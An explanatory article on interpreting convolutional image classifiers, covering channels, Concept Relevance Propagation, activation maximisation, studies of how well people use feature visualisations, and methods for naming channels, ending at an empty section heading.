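# Matching a channel of an image classifier to a concept and tracing its relevance to pixels

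## What channels, concepts and heatmaps are

An image classifier is a program that takes a photograph and returns a score for each class on a fixed list, such as "zebra", "horse" or "laptop computer". Many classifiers are convolutional neural networks, which are stacks of layers. Each layer computes its numbers from the numbers in the layer below, with the pixels at the bottom and the class scores at the top. The layers in between are called hidden layers. Anyone with a copy of the network can read every number these layers compute for a photograph, but working out what the numbers stand for is much harder, because training sets the layers' contents automatically and attaches no labels to them.

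One way to study an image classifier is to examine a hidden layer one channel at a time. A channel is the grid of outputs that a single filter produces across an image, and some channels respond to patterns that a person can name, such as stripes or fur. Researchers have developed ways to find what a channel responds to, estimate how much it contributed to one prediction, and show which pixels that contribution came from. Concept Relevance Propagation (CRP), introduced by Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues (2022) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation*, does all three. It applies most directly to convolutional networks, which are still a cornerstone of computer vision alongside the newer vision transformer, according to the chapter *Convolutional Neural Networks* in the textbook Dive into Deep Learning.

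### From pixels to class scores

A digital photograph is three grids of numbers, one each for red, green and blue. A convolutional filter is a much smaller block of numbers, called weights, often three wide and three high and as deep as the stack of grids it is applied to. The program places the filter over one patch of the image, multiplies each number in the patch by the weight at the same position, adds up the products and adds a constant called the bias. It then shifts the filter and repeats the calculation until it has covered the whole image.

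In an example from Dive into Deep Learning's *Multiple Input and Multiple Output Channels*, a 2×2 filter with no bias has two input grids. In one grid, the patch holds 1, 2, 4 and 5 and the weights are 1, 2, 3 and 4, so the products add up to 1 + 4 + 12 + 20 = 37. In the other, the patch holds 0, 1, 3 and 4 and the weights are 0, 1, 2 and 3, which gives 19. The filter's output at that position is 37 + 19 = 56.

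That one number measures how well the patch fits the filter. Suppose a filter has positive weights down its left side and matching negative weights down its right. On a patch of even grey, the products cancel and the result is zero. On a patch that is bright on the left and dark on the right, the result is large and positive, so the filter detects one kind of vertical edge. *Convolutional Networks*, a university course page from ESIEE, explains that a strong response, positive or negative, indicates a match with one of the patterns the filter responds to. Many networks then replace negative results with zero. A unit's activation is the number it finally outputs for a given image.

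The program uses the same weights at every position, so the activations from one filter form a grid, called a channel, that can be laid over the photograph. A layer that applies n filters at h × w positions produces h × w × n activations. VGG-16, an Oxford network used in many experiments on this subject, has 13 convolutional layers. For a photograph of 224 × 224 pixels, the last of them produces 512 channels of 14 × 14 activations each, or about 100,000 numbers. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* (Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues, 2018) describes such a layer as a cube, with two axes for position and one for the channel. A slice at one position contains every filter's response to the same patch, while a slice at one channel contains a single filter's response to every patch.

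An investigator could cut the cube in other ways, but cutting it by channel makes sense because a filter measures the same thing at every position. Achtibat and colleagues therefore take each channel to encode one concept. They present this as a simplification, and it fails for some channels. *Feature Visualization* (Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert, 2017) describes a unit in GoogLeNet, Google's image classifier, that responds to cats, foxes and car bodies. A channel that responds to several unrelated patterns like this is called polysemantic.

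The filters in the second layer slide over the channels of the first layer instead of over pixels. A 3 × 3 filter on top of another 3 × 3 filter draws on a 5 × 5 patch of the photograph, and each further layer widens the patch. Each layer also combines what the layer below has detected. For example, a filter that gives positive weight to bright-to-dark and dark-to-bright edges at alternating positions will respond to stripes. This requires no hand-written rule for stripes and no training label that mentions them. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues observed that GoogLeNet progresses from detecting edges in the early layers to detecting more complex shapes and parts of objects in the later ones. The middle layers contain detectors for things like buttons, patches of cloth and buildings, according to Google's 2018 post announcing *The Building Blocks of Interpretability*.

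The network's final layer combines the last set of activations into one number per class, called the class score or logit. The softmax then turns these scores into probabilities that add up to one. *Feature Visualization* describes a class's score as the evidence for that class, and its probability as how likely the class is given all the evidence. The probability of "zebra" can rise because the score for "horse" has fallen, with no new evidence of a zebra, so when explaining a prediction it is usually cleaner to explain the score.

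### The zebra and the two questions

In a hypothetical example, a classifier correctly labels a photograph of a zebra in dry grass "zebra". One channel in a late layer has high activations over the animal's flank and low activations over the grass, so an investigator suspects that the channel means "striped". This suspicion is typical, but it could be wrong in several ways. The channel might respond to any sharp boundary between black and white, including printed text. It might respond both to stripes and to something quite different. Or it might respond to stripes as suspected, while the score for "zebra" depends mainly on the legs and the shape of the head. BIFOLD's *AI – finally explainable to humans*, an announcement of CRP from one of the institutes behind it, makes a comparison with people, who need to see things like legs, hooves and a tail as well as a black-and-white striped surface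 to recognise a zebra.

In this field, a concept is a pattern that a person can recognise and name, such as "striped". A channel is a grid of numbers, and the claim that it represents "striped" is a hypothesis that evidence can support or undermine.

The investigator wants to know what the model recognised in the photograph and where in the image it was. The channel's activations are high over the flank, which partly answers the second question. But activations show only where the channel's pattern occurs, not whether the pattern affected the score for "zebra".

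An attribution method divides one output of the network among the channels or pixels used to compute it, and each one's share is its relevance. Suppose the score for "zebra" is 18. A method might assign 6 of that to the suspected stripe channel, 14 to other channels in the same layer that support "zebra", and −2 to channels that count against it. If the investigator asks about "horse" instead, using the same photograph, the stripe channel's activations don't change, but its relevance may well be negative because stripes are evidence against a horse. Unlike activation, relevance depends on the class as well as the channel and the image.

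Relevance also differs from activation in that it depends on the attribution method. Two people who run the same network on the same photograph will get the same activations, but if they use different attribution methods, they can get different relevances without either making a calculation error. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues wrote in 2018 that there did not yet seem to be a clear right answer about which method to use. A relevance of 6 is therefore an estimate specific to one method, and it needs checking by other means.

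If the method continues the division down to the pixels, colouring each pixel by its share produces a heatmap. A class heatmap shows how much each pixel counted for or against a class, with all the channels combined. In the zebra example, it would show the whole 18 divided among the pixels. A channel heatmap would show only the 6 that passed through the stripe channel.

Local explanations cover a single prediction, and the class heatmap is the standard example. Global explanations describe what a model, or one part of it, has learned in general. A set of images that strongly activate the stripe channel is a global explanation, and it stays the same whichever photograph the investigator is studying. If a class heatmap highlights the zebra's flank, the investigator still can't tell whether stripes, colour or outline mattered there. Images of striped fabrics and striped fish can help the investigator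 work out what the channel responds to, but not whether stripes affected the prediction for this photograph. Achtibat and colleagues call explanations that combine the two kinds "glocal".

### How the two questions came together

The technique for answering the "what" question predates modern image classifiers. In *Visualizing Higher-Layer Features of a Deep Network*, Erhan, Bengio and colleagues (2009) proposed characterising a hidden unit by the input that activates it most, which they called activation maximisation. One version searches a dataset for the images with the highest activation. The other starts from random noise and adjusts the pixels step by step to increase the activation. They tried the second version on small networks, using 28 × 28 pixel handwritten digits and 12 × 12 pixel patches of natural images, and ran it from nine random starting points. Most led to roughly the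 same pattern, which surprised them because nothing in the mathematics guaranteed it. Their networks had learned without class labels, at least for the digits, so the method showed what a unit responds to, but there was no prediction to explain.

Heatmaps for classifiers followed a few years later. In *Deep Inside Convolutional Networks*, Simonyan, Vedaldi and Zisserman (2013) built on the 2009 work but also used the gradient differently, to calculate how sensitive the class score for a single photograph was to a small change in each pixel. Later methods instead used various ways of dividing up the score itself. One of them, Layer-wise Relevance Propagation (LRP), which Sebastian Bach and colleagues published in 2015, passes the class score backwards through the network one layer at a time. At each layer, it divides the score among the units in proportion to what they contributed.

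A method that works backwards like this has to give every hidden unit a relevance before it can reach the pixels, so the numbers needed to rank channels by their importance to a prediction were available from the start. Researchers mostly discarded them. Achtibat and colleagues attribute this to how hard hidden units are to interpret. A high relevance for channel 274 is of little use to someone who doesn't know what that channel responds to.

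By 2017 Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert could use activation maximisation to generate detailed images for the channels of GoogLeNet. Google acknowledged in a post the following year that this work did not show how the units connect to what the network does in practice. *The Building Blocks of Interpretability* was an attempt to show that connection. For a photograph of a Labrador retriever, its interactive diagrams show the channels that contributed most to the class, each with a generated image as its icon. A reader can see, for example, that a detector for floppy ears supported the answer. Olah, Satyanarayan and colleagues estimated each contribution by multiplying a unit's activation by the rate at which the class score rises with it. When the reader points at a channel, the diagram lays that channel's activations over the photograph.

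One screen now showed both what the channel responded to and where it was active, but not which pixels its contribution to "Labrador retriever" came from. Olah and colleagues called their interfaces speculative. In particular, they doubted whether units keep a consistent meaning from one image to the next and whether any existing attribution method could be trusted. Achtibat and colleagues, who have a competing method, later described the work as an "informal proof-of-concept" and objected that its attribution relied on a linear approximation and that it illustrated channels only by maximising activation. Their criticism does not go much further than what Olah and colleagues had already conceded.

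CRP combined the two lines of work. Achtibat and colleagues posted it in 2022, and *Nature Machine Intelligence* published it in September 2023. They kept the backward pass of LRP, but at the layer of interest they set the relevance of every channel except the chosen one to zero, so only that channel's relevance is passed back to the pixels. They also proposed choosing a channel's example images by relevance instead of activation. Their original experiments mostly used VGG and ResNet networks.

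The method is still in use. *LLEXICORP* (2025) builds explanations for end users from its output. *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management* (2026) applies it to models that outline or locate objects, and *Localizing predictive concepts encoded in neural representations via hierarchical testing* (2026) applies it to a network that reads DNA sequences, again treating each filter as one concept. Continued use does not prove that the explanations are correct. Some newer methods use more than one channel per concept. *ConEx* (2026), for instance, locates a concept with a weighted combination of channels.

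### The steps in order

Fraunhofer HHI, the Berlin research institute where much of the work on CRP took place, separates preparation, which an investigator does once per model, from a stage specific to each prediction. The first two steps below belong to the preparation, the third belongs to the prediction stage, and the fourth is a check on the other three. For the zebra, the steps are as follows.

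1. Collect images. The investigator searches a large set of photographs for those that activate the suspected channel most, or generates such images from noise. The zebra photograph plays no part yet.
2. Name the concept. A person studies the collected images, proposes "striped", and checks the name against images that ought to activate the channel if the name is right and images that ought not to.
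3. Trace the relevance. The investigator passes the score for "zebra" back to the channel's layer, reads off the channel's share, and follows that share alone down to the pixels. With relevances in hand, it is also possible to return to the first step and choose better images.
4. Test the result. The investigator sets the channel's activations to zero, a procedure called ablation, runs the photograph through the network again and measures how far the score for "zebra" moves.

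## Finding the images that activate a channel most

Activation maximisation can either build images from noise or search a set of photographs. Both methods must turn a channel's grid of activations into a single score so that one grid can be ranked above another.

### Building an image from noise

To build an image that strongly activates a channel, a program holds the network's weights fixed and adjusts the image. This is the reverse of training, which adjusts the weights.

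1. Fill an image with random noise.
2. Run the image through the network as far as the chosen channel, and average the channel's activations over all positions. Call this average a(x), where x is the image.
3. Calculate the gradient of a(x), which is the rate at which a(x) would rise if each pixel value went up slightly.
4. Change every pixel value in proportion to its gradient, then return to step 2.

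The change in step 4 is

x ← x + η · ∂a(x)/∂x

where η, the step size, controls how far the image moves each time. If a(x) rises at a rate of 0.03 with the red value of one pixel, and η is 5, the step adds 0.15 to that red value. Zhu and Cangelosi (2025), in *Representation Understanding via Activation Maximization*, repeat the loop 1,000 times for each image.

The loop climbs to a peak, which may not be the highest. The starting point made little difference in the small networks of 2009. In a full-sized classifier, however, different random starts can reveal different things that a unit responds to, as Carloni (2025) reports in the thesis *Human-Aligned Deep Learning*, so it makes sense to generate several images per channel.

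In its plain form, the procedure typically produces something like coloured static. The formula doesn't reward an image for resembling a photograph. Networks are very sensitive to fine variation from one pixel to the next, and the gradient is often large in that direction, so the program keeps adding more of it, whereas photographs contain mostly broader patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi connect the problem to adversarial examples, which are images changed too slightly for a person to notice but enough to make a classifier give a wrong answer. An attacker can produce those by following a gradient through the pixels too. Miao and Matveev (2025), in *Application of Sensitivity Analysis Methods for Studying Neural Network Models*, also describe the images as often hard to make out and very different from real ones. The static activates the channel strongly, but a person can't learn much from it.

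Researchers have several remedies and usually combine a few of them. One is to subtract a penalty from the score, so that the program maximises a(x) − λR(x), where R(x) measures some unwanted property of the image and λ sets the weight of the penalty. *SALVE* (2025) penalises large pixel values and also total variation, which adds up the differences between neighbouring pixels and is much higher for static than for a picture made of smooth patches. If λ is too small, the static returns, and if it is too large, the program smooths away real detail.

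Another remedy is to disturb the image at random before each step. *SALVE* pads, shifts, rescales, rotates and crops it. A pattern of alternating single pixels can depend on its exact alignment with the filters, so a shift of one pixel may destroy its effect, while a stripe ten pixels wide would have nearly the same effect as before. Over many steps, only the patterns that keep their effect under these changes build up.

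The program can also adjust waves instead of pixels. A Fourier transform rewrites an image as a sum of waves of brightness, some broad and some fine, each with a strength (its magnitude) and a position (its phase). Zhu and Cangelosi start from random waves, convert them into an image at every step, and follow the gradient back to the waves. This change of variables can't suppress fine noise on its own, although they credit it with doing so. With plain gradient steps and equally weighted waves, the image changes exactly as it would if the program adjusted the pixels directly. Weighting the waves so that broad ones change faster than fine ones helps, as Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert did in 2017. A stricter method called MACO fixes the magnitudes at values typical of natural images and adjusts only the phases. *Zero-Shot Textual Explanations via Translating Decision-Critical Features* (2025)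 uses MACO to picture what groups of units respond to.

The strongest remedy is a learned image prior. The program adjusts the input to a separate image generator trained on photographs, so it can only reach images that the generator can produce. The results look far more natural. But if the stripes in the training photographs were mostly on animals, the generator may produce a whole animal for a channel that responds only to the stripes.

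All of these remedies rule images out, which makes it difficult to tell how much of the finished picture comes from the channel and how much from the remedy. *A Distributional View for Visual Mechanistic Interpretability* (2026) criticises hand-made penalties for this reason, since they may introduce biases of their own. It also criticises newer methods that steer an image generator with a text prompt, because turning images into a prompt loses information, and the loss is worse for units inside the network than for its outputs. The paper proposes a replacement, EnergyDPS, meant to avoid this loss.

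With the remedies in place, the generated images can show recognisable patterns. Zhu and Cangelosi generated images for three convolutional networks and one vision transformer. For the "ladybug" output, all four produced red and black spotted patterns. In the hidden layers of MobileNet, a small convolutional network, the images progressed from edges and fine textures through honeycombs and grids to things resembling fur, eyes and flowers. The transformer's images were more diffuse and had no clear outlines. However, Carloni tried the method on classifiers for medical scans and concluded that simple activation maximisation was not enough to give visual insight into them. A classifier could even become more accurate while the images generated from it became less interpretable.

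### Searching a set of photographs

The other procedure needs no gradient. The investigator runs every photograph in a dataset through the network, scores each one for the chosen channel, and keeps the k highest-scoring photographs, often eight or nine. The dataset is usually ImageNet, which contains more than a million labelled photographs and is used to train many classifiers.

*A Distributional View* lists needing less computation as an advantage of synthetic images over a search, but that depends on how many channels the investigator studies. Making nine synthetic images for one channel, at 1,000 steps each, takes 9,000 runs through the network. Searching the 50,000 photographs in ImageNet's validation set takes 50,000 runs, but each run gives a photograph's score for every channel at once. For all 512 channels in VGG-16's last convolutional layer, the search still takes 50,000 runs,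 while the synthetic images take about 4.6 million.

A photograph's score can be the sum or the maximum of the channel's activations across all positions. Suppose a channel has a 14 × 14 grid of activations. A photograph of open water produces an activation of 2 at all 196 positions, so its sum is 392 and its maximum is 2. A portrait of a man in a bow tie produces 30 at four positions and zero everywhere else, so its sum is 120 and its maximum is 30. The water ranks first by sum, and the portrait ranks first by maximum. The sum favours patterns that fill the picture or occur many times in it, while the maximum favours a single strong match, however small its area. If the investigator takes the activations before the network replaces negative values with zero, a photograph that contains both the channel's pattern and its opposite can get a low sum because the two cancel out. Achtibat and colleagues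 suggest counting only the positive values.

Achtibat and colleagues show how much the choice between sum and maximum can matter, using two channels from a VGG-16 trained on ImageNet. For channel 323 in the last convolutional layer, the eight photographs with the highest sums have a maritime theme, while the eight with the highest maximums mostly show the legs of long-haired dogs. For channel 126, one convolutional layer earlier, the photographs with the highest maximums show bow ties and neckties, and those with the highest sums show round shapes and the colour orange.

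They regard the dog legs and the orange shapes as misleading, and attribute them to the size of the pattern. Water texture usually covers much of a photograph and a bow tie covers little of it, so each channel gives odd results under the score that doesn't suit it. Their evidence that channel 323 is "really" about water comes from relevance, which also gives them another way to choose images. On average, the channel contributes most to classes such as "scuba diver", "sea snake" and "tiger shark". But the dog legs do produce channel 323's highest single activations in the dataset, so a complete account of what it responds to would have to include them.

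An investigator doesn't know the size of the pattern in advance. Earlier work by Zhi Chen and colleagues, which Achtibat and colleagues discuss, found that the sum suits simple patterns and the maximum suits complex ones. Complex patterns tend to appear in later layers, but choosing the score by depth can fail. Of these two channels, the one in the later layer needs the sum and the one in the earlier layer needs the maximum. Chen and colleagues proposed a compromise that takes the maximum within small blocks of the grid and then adds up the results. It also takes little computation to get both scores and compare the two sets of photographs. If the sets show different things, the investigator shouldn't name the channel from either one alone. Two sets can show the same thing even if they have no photograph in common. For example, a channel in an early layer might respond to red stripes, which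 appear in so many photographs that two sets of eight could have no overlap.

The top few photographs may also miss features that produce, say, 70% of the maximum activation, as Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues (2020) point out in *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization*. This matters most for polysemantic channels. If a channel reaches 30 for cats and 25 for car bodies, and the dataset has plenty of cats, all eight photographs may show cats.

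The choice of dataset also matters, since a search can't find a pattern that no photograph contains. Zhu and Cangelosi give this as a reason to prefer synthetic images. A dataset can also be too uniform. When Achtibat and colleagues studied a network that identifies bird species, the collected images often showed whole birds, which share many features. After they added ImageNet photographs to the search, it became much easier to see that one channel responded to small dots and another to red spots. They chose these images by relevance, but choosing them by activation would present the same difficulty.

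### Cropping and masking the photographs

A photograph contains far more than the pattern that gave it a high score, and people tend to notice the wrong part. One remedy is to crop it to the receptive field of the most active unit, which is the patch of the image that can influence that unit's activation. This removes distractions without removing anything that affected the activation.

To find the patch, Achtibat and colleagues start at the most active position and pass a value backwards through the network, dividing it equally among all the connected units in each layer and ignoring the weights. The pixels that receive any of it make up the receptive field. Near the edge of an image, part of the field falls outside it, so the crops differ in size unless the program pads them.

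Cropping helps most in the early and middle layers, because receptive fields grow with depth. In VGG-16's last convolutional layer, a unit's receptive field is 196 pixels wide and the whole photograph is 224 pixels wide, so a crop removes little.

For these later layers, Achtibat and colleagues add a mask. They trace the channel's own activations back to the pixels, with no class involved, to get a heatmap of what activated it. They then smooth the heatmap and black out the parts of the photograph where the smoothed heatmap is below 40% of its highest value. Stretching the channel's grid over the photograph is simpler, but the result is blurry because each activation on a 14 × 14 grid covers a square 16 pixels wide.

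Achtibat and colleagues describe a channel whose top photographs seem to have no common subject. One shows a field of flowers, where the crop and heatmap reveal that the channel responded to some red and orange pots near the bottom left corner. The other photographs also contain something red or orange. Another channel responded to stripes on a bird's breast in one photograph and to thin, hair-like sparks beside a drill in another, although a viewer is more likely to notice a red dot on the bird's head and a bright blue spark from the drill. Achtibat and colleagues admit in a footnote that these more noticeable features fooled them too.

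A masked photograph looks more conclusive than a full one, partly because of choices the investigator made. The 40% threshold is a convention, and the heatmap depends on the attribution method. It is safer to look at the full photograph as well.

### How well people can use the images

Synthetic images were popular for years before anyone measured whether they help people predict what a hidden channel will do. Borowski and colleagues ran the first such test, using channels from GoogLeNet. On each trial, a participant saw nine images that strongly activated a channel and nine that activated it very little. The participant then chose which of two new photographs, one from each extreme, strongly activated the channel, so guessing would be right 50% of the time.

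In the main experiment, which had ten participants, people chose correctly 82% of the time with synthetic images and 92% of the time with photographs. With no examples, their accuracy was close to chance. They were also more confident with photographs, and their correct answers came 3.7 seconds faster on average. This surprised Borowski and colleagues, who had included the photographs only as a baseline. In a second experiment, 23 participants chose correctly 91% of the time with photographs and 72% of the time with synthetic images. When people saw only one strongly activating image, as in many publications, accuracy fell to 73% with a photograph and about 65% with a synthetic image. Experts did no better than lay participants. Channels that researchers had hand-picked as easy to interpret gave slightly better results than random ones, but the difference was not statistically significant.

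One objection is that the test favored photographs, because the two images to choose between were photographs too. Borowski and colleagues reply that people want to know how a network behaves on photographs, so that is the right thing to test. This seems fair for explaining a prediction about a photograph. It is less convincing as a reason to reject synthetic images in general, since they might still help with other questions, such as how two networks differ. The test also covered only one method of making synthetic images, which Olah, Mordvintsev and Schubert introduced in 2017.

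*Capability ≠ Interpretability* (2026) makes a more recent criticism that applies to both kinds of image. In one of its example trials, a person can choose correctly just by grouping the images by subject. The images that activate the unit least make it obvious that the unit does not detect corn, which is enough to choose correctly even though it remains hard to say what the unit does detect. A score of 92% may therefore overstate how well people understand a channel. The paper describes a control that replaces the strongly activating images with ones that carry almost no information about the unit. If the test measures only understanding, people should then do no better than guessing.

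Supporters of synthetic images also argued that they help separate what activates a channel from what merely appears alongside it. Photographs of dogs' eyes nearly always contain dogs' faces, so they can't show which of the two activates the channel. A synthetic image could contain eyes alone. If this works, people who have seen synthetic images should be better at predicting how the channel's activation changes when part of a photograph is removed.

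In *How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?*, Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues (2021) tested this with 323 online participants. They took a photograph that strongly activated a GoogLeNet channel and made two copies, each with a 90 × 90 pixel square covering a different place. In one copy the square lowered the activation as much as possible, and in the other as little as possible. Participants had to choose the copy that activated the channel more.

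People who had seen synthetic images were right about 67% of the time. Those who had seen photographs, partly blurred photographs or a mixture of photographs and synthetic images scored 66% to 67%, and those who had seen no examples scored 60%. Always choosing the copy that left the main object visible, which requires no information about the channel, scored 63%. The two lead authors took the test and did only 1 to 6 percentage points better than the online participants, so carelessness doesn't explain the low scores. The square's fixed size and shape may account for some of the difficulty, because it can't cover an eye without covering much of the face. The experiment still doesn't support the claim that synthetic images are better at revealing causes.

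Newer methods such as MACO might do better. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) adapts the covered-square test to compare MACO with the 2017 method on VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a vision transformer. However, it uses units from the output layer, which correspond to named classes, so its results don't establish how useful MACO is for hidden channels.

Researchers also hoped that larger networks would be easier to interpret, since they have more units and might not need a single unit to respond to several patterns. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, repeated the two-photograph test on 767 units from nine networks and collected more than 130,000 responses. The networks ranged from GoogLeNet, with 6.8 million weights, to ConvNeXt-B, with 89 million. Some were trained on about a million images and others on 400 million.

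Neither the size of the network nor the amount of training data made a practical difference to people's scores. With photographs as examples, people scored about 80% for all nine networks. They scored slightly lower for the newest designs, ConvNeXt and the vision transformer, than for GoogLeNet, which was almost ten years old. For every network, people scored higher with photographs than with synthetic images. The gap was smaller, though still large, for a version of ResNet-50 trained to withstand adversarial examples, because its synthetic images were more useful than those of the ordinary version.

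The 80% applies only to an easy version of the task, in which one photograph activates the unit about as strongly as any in ImageNet and the other about as weakly. When Zimmermann and colleagues chose photographs with less extreme activations, scores fell sharply. People can apparently learn to recognise a channel's extremes from a handful of examples without learning how it responds to ordinary photographs, which are most of what a classifier processes. A name based on the top nine images therefore needs checking against photographs that activate the channel moderately.

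### Synthetic images that mislead

Synthetic images can also misrepresent a channel. Geirhos, Zimmermann and colleagues (2023), in *Don't trust your eyes*, call a visualisation method unreliable if someone can change a unit's visualisation without changing how the unit behaves on the relevant data. They showed that the standard method for making synthetic images fails this test. They modified trained networks so that a unit's synthetic image showed the Mona Lisa, or so that all 512 units in a layer produced nearly the same image, and the networks still classified photographs as accurately, or almost as accurately, as before. This is possible because an image that starts as noise looks unlike a photograph at every stage, so a network can respond to the two differently.

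*Manipulating Feature Visualizations with Gradient Slingshots* (2024) reaches a similar result with a different method. In one experiment, the method made the synthetic images for the "wolf spider" output of a ResNet-50 resemble a Dalmatian, while the network kept most of its accuracy. The method outperformed ProxPulse, an earlier manipulation technique, on every measure in the comparison.

Geirhos and colleagues suggest that a company might do this to hide part of a model's behaviour from an outside auditor, though they concede that the scenario may rarely be plausible. It requires the ability to change the network itself, so an investigator who trained the network, or who trusts its source, has little reason to worry about sabotage. Searching a dataset of photographs also offers some protection. The manipulations by Geirhos and colleagues leave the network's responses to photographs almost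 unchanged, so the search should return much the same images as before. But someone who can retrain a network could also try to alter which photographs activate a channel most.

Their findings about ordinary networks matter more for everyday use. If a synthetic image of a cat shows what the network looks for in cats, it should activate roughly the same units as photographs of cats do. Geirhos and colleagues compared the two layer by layer in a network that nobody had tampered with, and found that synthetic images mostly activated different units. They concluded that synthetic images do not explain how networks process natural ones. They also proved that nobody can guarantee that synthetic images are reliable without already knowing a good deal about the network's structure, and suggested designing networks whose structure would allow such a guarantee.

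Geirhos and colleagues still consider synthetic images useful, and the human tests partly support this view. Participants who scored 82% with synthetic images had learned something from them about how channels respond to photographs. Synthetic images can also suggest ideas that a dataset would not, such as that a channel responds to eyes without a face. The investigator can then test the idea on photographs that show one without the other.

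## Naming the concept and checking the name

A name such as "striped" is based on eight or nine images, but it implies how the channel will respond to photographs nobody has looked at yet. An investigator can choose the name by eye, compare the channel's response with labelled pixels, have a trained model write a description, or match the images to words using a model trained on captions. Any of these methods can produce a plausible but wrong name.

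### A person's judgement

Naming a channel by eye requires no labelled data, and the person isn't restricted to a list of words. But it takes time, since a single layer can have hundreds of channels. People also tend to pick out whatever is most noticeable, like the red dot on the bird's head, and they don't always agree.

*Network Dissection* (Bau, Zhou and colleagues, 2017) measured how far people agree on channel names. People had named the channels of AlexNet, an early convolutional network, after it was trained to recognise scenes. Online raters saw 15 images per channel, with the active patches highlighted, and said whether the name described most of the patches. They accepted the names of 194 of 256 channels in the last convolutional layer and 57 of 96 in the first. A second group of raters checked the accepted names and agreed with 91% of them in the last layer and 82% in the first.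 People seem to find the colours and textures of early layers harder to describe consistently than objects. It therefore helps to have two people name a channel separately, before either has seen the prediction that needs explaining, and to keep both names if they differ.

### Comparing the channel with labelled pixels

Bau and colleagues wanted to name a channel's concept by calculation instead of relying on a person. Their method, Network Dissection, requires photographs in which every pixel is already labelled. They merged several existing collections into one called Broden, which covers objects, object parts, scenes, materials, textures and colours. They then tested each channel against 1,197 concepts. The procedure has four steps.

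1. Run every photograph through the network and find the activation that the channel exceeds at only 0.5% of positions.
2. Stretch the channel's grid to the size of the photograph, and mark every pixel above that level as active.
3. For each concept, measure how well the active pixels match the pixels labelled with the concept.
4. Give the channel the best-matching concept, as long as the match is good enough.

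The measure in step 3 is intersection over union (IoU):

IoU = Σ |M(x) ∩ L(x)| / Σ |M(x) ∪ L(x)|

M(x) is the set of active pixels in photograph x, L(x) is the set of pixels labelled with the concept, and the sums run over all the photographs. Suppose a channel has 400 active pixels, 600 pixels are labelled "striped", and 250 pixels are in both sets. The union is 400 + 600 − 250 = 750, so the IoU is 250/750, or about 0.33, compared with 1 for a perfect match.

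Bau and colleagues accept a name if the IoU is above 0.04. With the same totals, 39 shared pixels would be enough, so a channel could be named "striped" with nine-tenths of its active pixels outside any stripes. The threshold is still well above chance, because only 0.5% of positions count as active and a chance overlap would give an IoU of 0.005 at most. The 0.5% rule also limits how high the score can go. If a concept covers 10% of all pixels, its IoU can't exceed 0.05 even when every active pixel falls inside it. Bau and colleagues report that other thresholds change the number of named channels but not the ranking of networks. This is reassuring for comparing networks, which was their aim, but less so for anyone relying on the name of one channel.

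Stripes are particularly awkward because Broden labels textures for whole images, not individual pixels. If the channel is active on a tenth of each striped image and nowhere else, its IoU for "striped" is only 0.10, even though the name is right.

The fixed list of concepts causes other errors. If the right concept isn't in Broden, the method can only assign a similar one or leave the channel unnamed. It named one AlexNet channel "crosswalk" where a person had written "horizontal lines", and another "chequered" where a person had written "windows". Raters found Network Dissection's names descriptive for 71% of channels in the last layer and 37% in the first, counting only channels whose human-written names raters had accepted.

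### Having a model write the description

MILAN, which Hernandez, Schwettmann and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Natural Language Descriptions of Deep Visual Features*, removes the fixed list. It requires a large set of human descriptions to learn from. For each of about 20,000 units in seven networks, three people looked at the 15 most activating images, with the active regions marked, and described what the regions had in common. Hernandez and colleagues used the resulting 60,000 descriptions to train two models. One estimates p(d | E), the probability that a person would write description d for a set of images E. The other estimates p(d), the probability that a person would write d for any unit at all. MILAN then looks for the description with the highest value of

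log p(d | E) − λ log p(d)

where λ is 0.2. The second term counts against phrases that would suit almost anything. Suppose "animals" has a probability of 0.10 for the images and 0.05 in general, while "striped animals" has 0.09 for the images and 0.001 in general. With natural logarithms the scores are −1.70 and −1.03, so MILAN chooses "striped animals", although "animals" was slightly more probable for these images.

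Hernandez and colleagues compared MILAN's descriptions with human ones using BERTScore, an automatic measure of how similar two texts are in meaning. On an ImageNet-trained ResNet that MILAN had not learned from, MILAN scored 0.35 and Network Dissection scored 0.25. Some of MILAN's mistakes were serious. It called brass instruments noodle dishes, gave vague answers such as "similar color patterns", and sometimes described the surroundings instead of the marked region. The human descriptions are an imperfect standard, because their writers saw only the most activating images. Hernandez and colleagues present the comparison as a sanity check on their models, not as direct evidence that MILAN is reliable.

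### Matching images to words

The fourth route uses CLIP, a model that turns an image or a phrase into a list of numbers called an embedding. CLIP is trained on captioned images to give each image and its caption similar embeddings. It can therefore score how well any phrase fits any photograph, so nobody has to label photographs by hand.

In *CLIP-Dissect*, Oikarinen and Weng (2022) start with unlabelled photographs and a list of candidate words, usually the 20,000 most common in English. They record the channel's average activation on each photograph and CLIP's score for each photograph paired with each word, then look for the word whose scores best follow the activations. If four photographs activate the channel at 30, 22, 3 and 1, and their CLIP scores for "striped" are 0.31, 0.28, 0.17 and 0.19, "striped" is a good candidate. The matching formula they settled on gives most weight to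 highly activating photographs and, like MILAN's, penalises words that would suit any photograph.

The method takes four minutes to name every channel in five layers of a ResNet-50. Oikarinen and Weng tested it on output units, whose correct names are the class names. It found the exact name for 58% of 267 output units in a scene classifier, compared with 44% for Network Dissection. In a separate check of 500 randomly chosen units, its descriptions were a good match for 65.5%. Oikarinen and Weng acknowledge that it sometimes gives a low-level pattern a name that is too high-level. It also can't name a pattern "parallel lines" if its list of candidate names contains only single words.

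*Mechanistic understanding and validation of large AI models with SemanticLens* (Dreyer, Berend and colleagues, 2025) names a channel using only the images that activate it most, usually 30. It crops each image with CRP to remove irrelevant surroundings, embeds the crops with a CLIP-type model and averages the embeddings. The investigator supplies a list of phrases, and the channel gets the one whose embedding is closest to this average. If no phrase fits better than an empty one, the channel stays unnamed. Leaving channels unnamed proved useful in a ResNet-50, where some of them affected the score for "ox". When Dreyer and colleagues looked at the images for these channels, they found that the channels responded to Indian people, palm trees and watermarks, all of which happen to accompany oxen in ImageNet.

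The average embedding represents whatever the images have in common, including things that have no effect on the channel. CLIP may also treat two patterns as alike when the classifier does not. For example, Dreyer and colleagues note that the stripes on a zebra and on a striped fish are close in meaning but may have quite different functions in a network that has to tell the two animals apart.

### Why the top images cannot confirm a name

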